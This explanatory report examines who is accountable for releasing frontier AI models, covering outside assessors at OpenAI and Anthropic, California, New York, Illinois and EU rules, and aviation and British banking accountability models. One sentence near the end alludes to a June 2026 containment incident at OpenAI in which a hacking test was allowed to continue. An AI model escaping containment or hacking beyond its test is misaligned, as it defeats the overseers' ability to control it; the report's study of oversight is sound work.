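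| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models and systems, in little published detail | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

#### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Many AI safety researchers said these terms did not match Altman's promise. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees. None had access to Slack, the messaging system staff use to discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which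 could discourage employees with the most worrying information from making contact.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of the restrictions comes largely from the announcements.

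Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Korbak considered Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees careful about what they tell an assessor.

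OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and can obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors had deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

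Altman had promised more than small pilots, though the lack of standards is a fair reason to start with them. METR's terms at Anthropic, announced a month earlier, show that a developer could offer wider access in the same circumstances. Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was central to Amodei's proposal. Even thorough testing of a model may not reveal whether anyone skipped a required review.

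### Whether an assessor can delay a release

Neither company's published terms give an assessor the power to delay a release. The companies don't promise to wait for a report, and OpenAI could launch a model while Apollo is still working on its first report about it. A company may choose to wait if an assessor warns of a danger, as it may for any adviser.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closer to turning an outside review into a decision, because it can demand a review of a Risk Report and, in the special case described earlier, refuse to approve the report. OpenAI's charity could use assessors in the same way. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, which Apollo and METR can't, but it may lack the technical staff they have. OpenAI could require assessors to send urgent findings, unredacted, straight to the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. Transluce and OpenAI intend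 to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, which may offer a small opportunity for this because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

A developer that does not want to give outsiders a veto could still promise them time to review a model before its release. It could agree not to release the model until an assessor has had the complete test results for two weeks and has sent its opinion to the board. The chief executive could still launch against the assessor's advice, but only after the directors had seen it.

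### A promise to comply, or the freedom to publish and resign

Meta's promise to comply has produced the most reliable results. Meta carries out the Oversight Board's rulings on posts even when it disagrees, and nobody has to resign or organise a petition. But Meta wrote the promise and kept it narrow, so the board has found it much easier to change decisions on individual posts than to change Meta's policies. No leading AI developer has made a similar public promise to an outside panel about releasing models.

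Outside reviewers can publish or resign over subjects that a company would never include in such a promise, but the effects are less predictable. The resignations of nine board members added to the pressure that led Axon to pause its drone. Acquisti's resignation from Google's council did not change any product, and Google closed the council a few days later. METR's reports gave the public an independent estimate of how fast Anthropic was moving and an informed second opinion on its threshold, but there is no public evidence that they changed a release.

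An assessor's access and its right to publish both depend on the company's consent unless a statute requires the audit, but publication is harder for the company to take back. Anthropic could end METR's access, but METR could tell the public, and the findings it had already published would remain available. An assessor who needs the company's approval to publish lacks that protection, so the right to publish without approval is probably worth more to outsiders than a few extra weeks of access.

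## Laws that make a company say who is responsible

Embedded assessors need the developer's consent, but Illinois requires one kind of outside review. Its law otherwise resembles those of California and New York. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. The three state laws and the code all deal with responsibility inside the company, but none requires a developer to name the person who decides whether to release a model.

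### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in effect since January 1, 2026. Most of its requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

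The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model, and "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure that staff carry out the rest. A paragraph about legal and compliance reviews would probably satisfy the governance requirement. The company doesn't have to state who decides whether to deploy a model or who can refuse.

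If a company fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that promises that a particular committee will approve every release breaks the law if it skips the committee even once, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate governance".

The company pays the penalty, not its officers or directors. A developer with revenue of just over $500 million a year takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

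SB 53 may do more to inform directors than to identify who makes the decision. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share each report at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. Directors who received such a report could hardly claim ignorance in an oversight suit like the Boeing case. They also could hardly defend a breach of the framework as an ordinary business risk, because such a breach is now illegal.

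The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies California's phrase about governance practices but requires the framework to describe them "in detail". The attorney general can recover up to $1 million from the company for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The version that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, went further by requiring a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments removed the duty to designate anyone. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements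 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". But a duty to designate people is already specific, so the legislature more likely dropped it to bring the whole law into line with California's.

New York law requires a large developer to file a statement that lists three contact people. The first is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the government, a job that a junior lawyer could do. The state office that administers the law can write new reporting rules, so it might be able to ask for the decision-maker's name without new legislation.

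### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires three contact people, starting January 1, 2027. Its requirement to publish a framework starts a year later and uses the same words about governance practices. The company pays the penalties, which match New York's.

The new element is an annual independent audit, which also starts in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first US law to require large AI developers to have one, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires it. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted versions of everything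 the developer publishes under the act. The developer must publish the audit report, with appropriate redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

The report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the law's requirements. To assess empowerment seriously, an auditor would have to find out whether the responsible person has a budget, sees the test results in time and can hold up a launch. At Google, an auditor could ask which office is the "appropriate governance function" that accepts a model's remaining risk. Google could redact trade secrets and security details from the published report, but it would struggle to argue that the name of an office is either.

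However, Illinois's SB 315 does not require a developer to designate anyone as responsible for compliance. The history of the wording may explain this. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a stricter version of SB 53, but the governor vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, and auditors to assess how well they had done so. SB 315's audit clause closely follows the requirement for auditors, but SB 315 has no equivalent of the requirement for developers. If a developer has put nobody in charge, the auditor can report that, but the developer has not clearly broken the law. The lead auditor is the only individual SB 315 requires to sign anything.

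### The EU's four responsibilities

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers structure in much more detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. Developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. Under Article 101 of the act, the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

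A company that follows the code must allocate four responsibilities. If it allocates them as follows, the code presumes that it has met this requirement:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
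| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including risk assessments | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board or independent body whether the system is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |

Under the strictest rule, in the third row, the executive who monitors the risk "must not also be responsible" for the business activities that produce it. Whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would qualify depends on what else the officer runs. The company must also give the people in all four roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

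The four responsibilities do not include deciding whether to release a model. A company must determine that a model's risks are acceptable before putting it on the market, but the code lets the company choose who determines this. The company must keep track of its key decisions and show evidence of them to the EU's AI Office on request, so a regulator can find out more than the public can. Google DeepMind's statement that it has allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" closely follows the code's wording, which a company can repeat without publishing the allocation itself.

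| Law | What it requires about responsibility | Who pays | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A description of "governance practices" | The company | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same in detail, plus three named contacts | The company | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same as California, plus three named contacts and an audit of senior staff's powers | The company | Contacts in 2027, framework and audit in 2028 |
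| EU code | Four responsibilities, allocated to suitable levels of the company | The company, under the AI Act | August 2, 2025; enforcement a year later |

### One OpenAI release, several responsible bodies

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets these laws. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

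Suppose OpenAI releases a model in California and the EU on the same day, and criminals soon use it in a damaging cyberattack. The officials who investigate will find different bodies responsible:

| Who asks | Responsible body | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general, under SB 53 | OpenAI OpCo LLC | Complying with the published framework |
| The European Commission | OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the risk | Complying with the EU code |
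| Anyone who wants to know who approved the launch | The chief executive or a delegate, under the Preparedness Framework | The release decision |
| California's attorney general, under the 2025 memorandum | The OpenAI Foundation | Keeping its safety committee able to halt a release |

California's attorney general appears twice in the table because he has to deal with a different body depending on which document he relies on.

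The two companies responsible for compliance have no stated power over the release. The chief executive has that power, but the section on responsibility doesn't mention him and only refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for "additional detail". None of these answers is evasive in itself, since a company that operates in many countries needs a legal entity to answer for it in each, and the EU's rules apply to the "provider" of a model.

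The Irish board runs the company that provides the model in the EU, so in principle it could refuse to offer the model there. However, the framework doesn't describe how the board would refuse, or require anyone to bring a launch to it. OpenAI promises to present material changes in the framework to the Irish board and the Foundation's safety committee "for oversight", but this promise doesn't cover individual models. OpenAI also writes that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, without identifying who approves it. The full version that goes to the AI Office may be clearer.

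The two frameworks also cover different dangers. The legal framework uses about the same threshold of harm as SB 53, far below the Preparedness Framework's. The legal framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as interference in an election, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. For a model whose main danger is manipulation, the reference to Appendix B therefore leads to a procedure designed for other risks, though the chief executive presumably still makes the decision.

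Having two frameworks may also affect what California can enforce. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex rested on the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has since designated the newer one as its framework under SB 53, so breaking a rule that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may no longer count as a failure to comply. The reference to Appendix B might bring that page within the law, but a court would have to decide. OpenAI would still risk a penalty for any materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it appeared in.

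### Aviation's accountable executive

American aviation rules require what the AI laws leave out. Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations obliges airlines to run a safety management system, and since 2024 it has also covered some smaller operators and aircraft manufacturers. Each company must identify one accountable executive. The FAA's *Designation and responsibilities of required safety management personnel*, from the Federal Aviation Administration, sets four tests. Whatever other jobs this person has, he or she must:

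- be the final authority over the operations that the company's certificate allows;
- control the money those operations need;
- control the staff they need;
- retain ultimate responsibility for their safety.

An airline therefore can't name a safety manager who has to ask someone else for a budget. If the same tests were applied to AI developers, OpenAI's chief executive would pass, and the chair of its Safety Advisory Group would fail the first three. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei presumably controls the money and the staff, but he shares the final decision on risk with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear whether the officer's approval is part of the final authority or a check on it, so the company would have to decide. Google's Launch Review forum could not qualify, because it isn't a person.

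Under *Safety accountability and authority*, a section of the FAA's Part 5, the company must also define what managers other than the top executive are accountable for, and identify which levels of management may accept a safety risk. For example, a mechanic's supervisor might be able to accept a small risk, while a vice-president would have to decide on a larger one. A company that named only an "appropriate governance function" would not meet this requirement, because the phrase doesn't identify a level of management.

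These rules work alongside a regulator, the FAA, which can suspend the certificate an airline needs to fly. None of the three state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so an accountable executive at an AI company would have less to fear from the government.

### Britain's senior managers

British financial regulation goes further by making the responsible person liable. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 in response to problems exposed by the financial crisis. Its purpose, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), is to make the most senior decision-makers accountable for their actions. The PRA supervises the safety of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave.

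A senior manager needs a regulator's approval before starting the job, and the firm must submit a *statement of responsibilities* that sets out what the manager will answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that failure. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped it before the regime began.

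A British manager can therefore be honest, hard-working and still liable, whereas Delaware's duty of oversight catches only bad faith.

The case most like a model release involved the bank TSB. In 2018 it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many customers out. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In April 2023 the PRA also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly supervised the supplier that built the system. Under a similar law, an AI executive who accepted a contractor's word that a model's safeguards worked could also be personally fined.

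### Whether the British rules changed conduct

Most of the evidence that the regime works comes from the people it covers and the regulators who run it. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) adds that the PRA thought senior people were taking more responsibility and had become easier to hold to account. An earlier study by the trade body UK Finance was also positive, with most of the bankers who took part saying they had seen meaningful change, according to Freshfields' *UK Finance report on the impact of the Senior Managers*.

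Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the PRA surveyed only 120 firms, less than a tenth of those it regulates. I worry more about who answered than about the sample size. A bank risks trouble if it tells its own supervisor that the supervisor's rules have had no effect. A better test would compare similar firms inside and outside the regime. That was possible for a time, because banks joined in 2016 and most other financial firms only in December 2019, but a survey of firms already under the rules doesn't provide that comparison.

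The enforcement numbers are small:

- In the regime's first seven years, the FCA opened 64 investigations into senior managers and took action in one, according to Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR*. More than half were still open.
- The FCA opened 12 such cases in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in the part of 2024 that HSF Kramer (2024) covered. Since 2022 it had taken action in two cases and closed at least 28 others.
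- About 0.02 per cent of senior manager posts are under FCA investigation at any time, by the count in Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA*.

The one case in the first count was that of Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* puts his 2018 fine at more than £642,430. Staley was fined for his own conduct, because he had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter to the bank. His case provides little evidence on whether regulators can hold a manager responsible for failures lower down, as an AI law would need them to do. Abarca's case is better evidence because he was fined for poor supervision.

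Low numbers could mean that managers behave well because they fear a penalty, or that they have worked out how unlikely one is. Cary and Kerr think the regime may be deterring misconduct but are unsure whether it holds senior people to account for breaches. That seems about right. The surveys suggest that managers now know what they are responsible for, which has some value even if few of them ever pay a fine.

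The UK government wants to keep individual accountability but reduce the regulatory burden. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* sets a goal, shared with both regulators, of halving that burden. The first changes came in 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) calls them tweaks and says more substantial ones should follow in a second phase.

### Should one person answer for a release?

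Naming one person before the launch addresses the problem of many hands, because the groups involved can't later blame one another. It also helps before anything goes wrong. If OpenAI had had an accountable executive for containment in June 2026, its on-call staff would have known whom to wake before they let the hacking test continue.

The aviation tests add a second advantage because the person who answers for a failure had the power to prevent it. Personal liability adds a third, because a fine that is trivial to a company can matter a great deal to an individual. A regulatory specialist quoted by GRIP said directors lose interest when they hear about companies being fined but "sit up and pay attention" when they might be fined or disqualified themselves.

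One objection is that the company will choose a scapegoat. A developer could name a head of safety who has no say over launch dates, then dismiss that person after an accident while the executives who insisted on the date keep their jobs. This is a strong argument against a law that requires only a name, but a weaker one against a rule like Part 5, under which a head of safety without money, staff or final authority would not qualify. Even then, other people may deserve part of the blame. Thompson judges each person by what they caused and chose, and the law should likewise hold people besides the accountable executive responsible for their part.

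Another objection is that people who face personal penalties become too cautious. Good candidates may refuse the job, and those who accept may spend their time collecting evidence that they acted reasonably. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* lists a related problem, a lack of diversity in recruitment, among the British regime's unintended consequences. This may be because firms prefer candidates who look safe to a regulator. Some extra caution may be welcome in AI releases, but it would be one-sided, because an executive would expect blame for releasing a model that helped attackers but probably not for withholding one that would have helped hospitals defend their networks.

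The hardest objection to answer is that the accountable person will usually be the chief executive, who also has the strongest reasons to launch. OpenAI's rules already put one identifiable person in charge of the release, but nobody below the board can stop that person. Naming the chief executive makes it clear whom to blame for a bad release, but it makes such a release less likely only if the fear of blame deters the chief executive.

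The EU code partly addresses this by separating the executives who own the risk from the one who monitors it. A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a developer to name two executives. The first would be accountable for safety and would have to pass the four aviation tests. The second would work outside research and products, and their written objection would go to a board committee before the launch. The chief executive would still answer for the release, but would no longer be the only person to judge whether it was safe. From 2028, Illinois's auditors could check whether the second executive had any real power, because the law already requires them to examine "empowerment".
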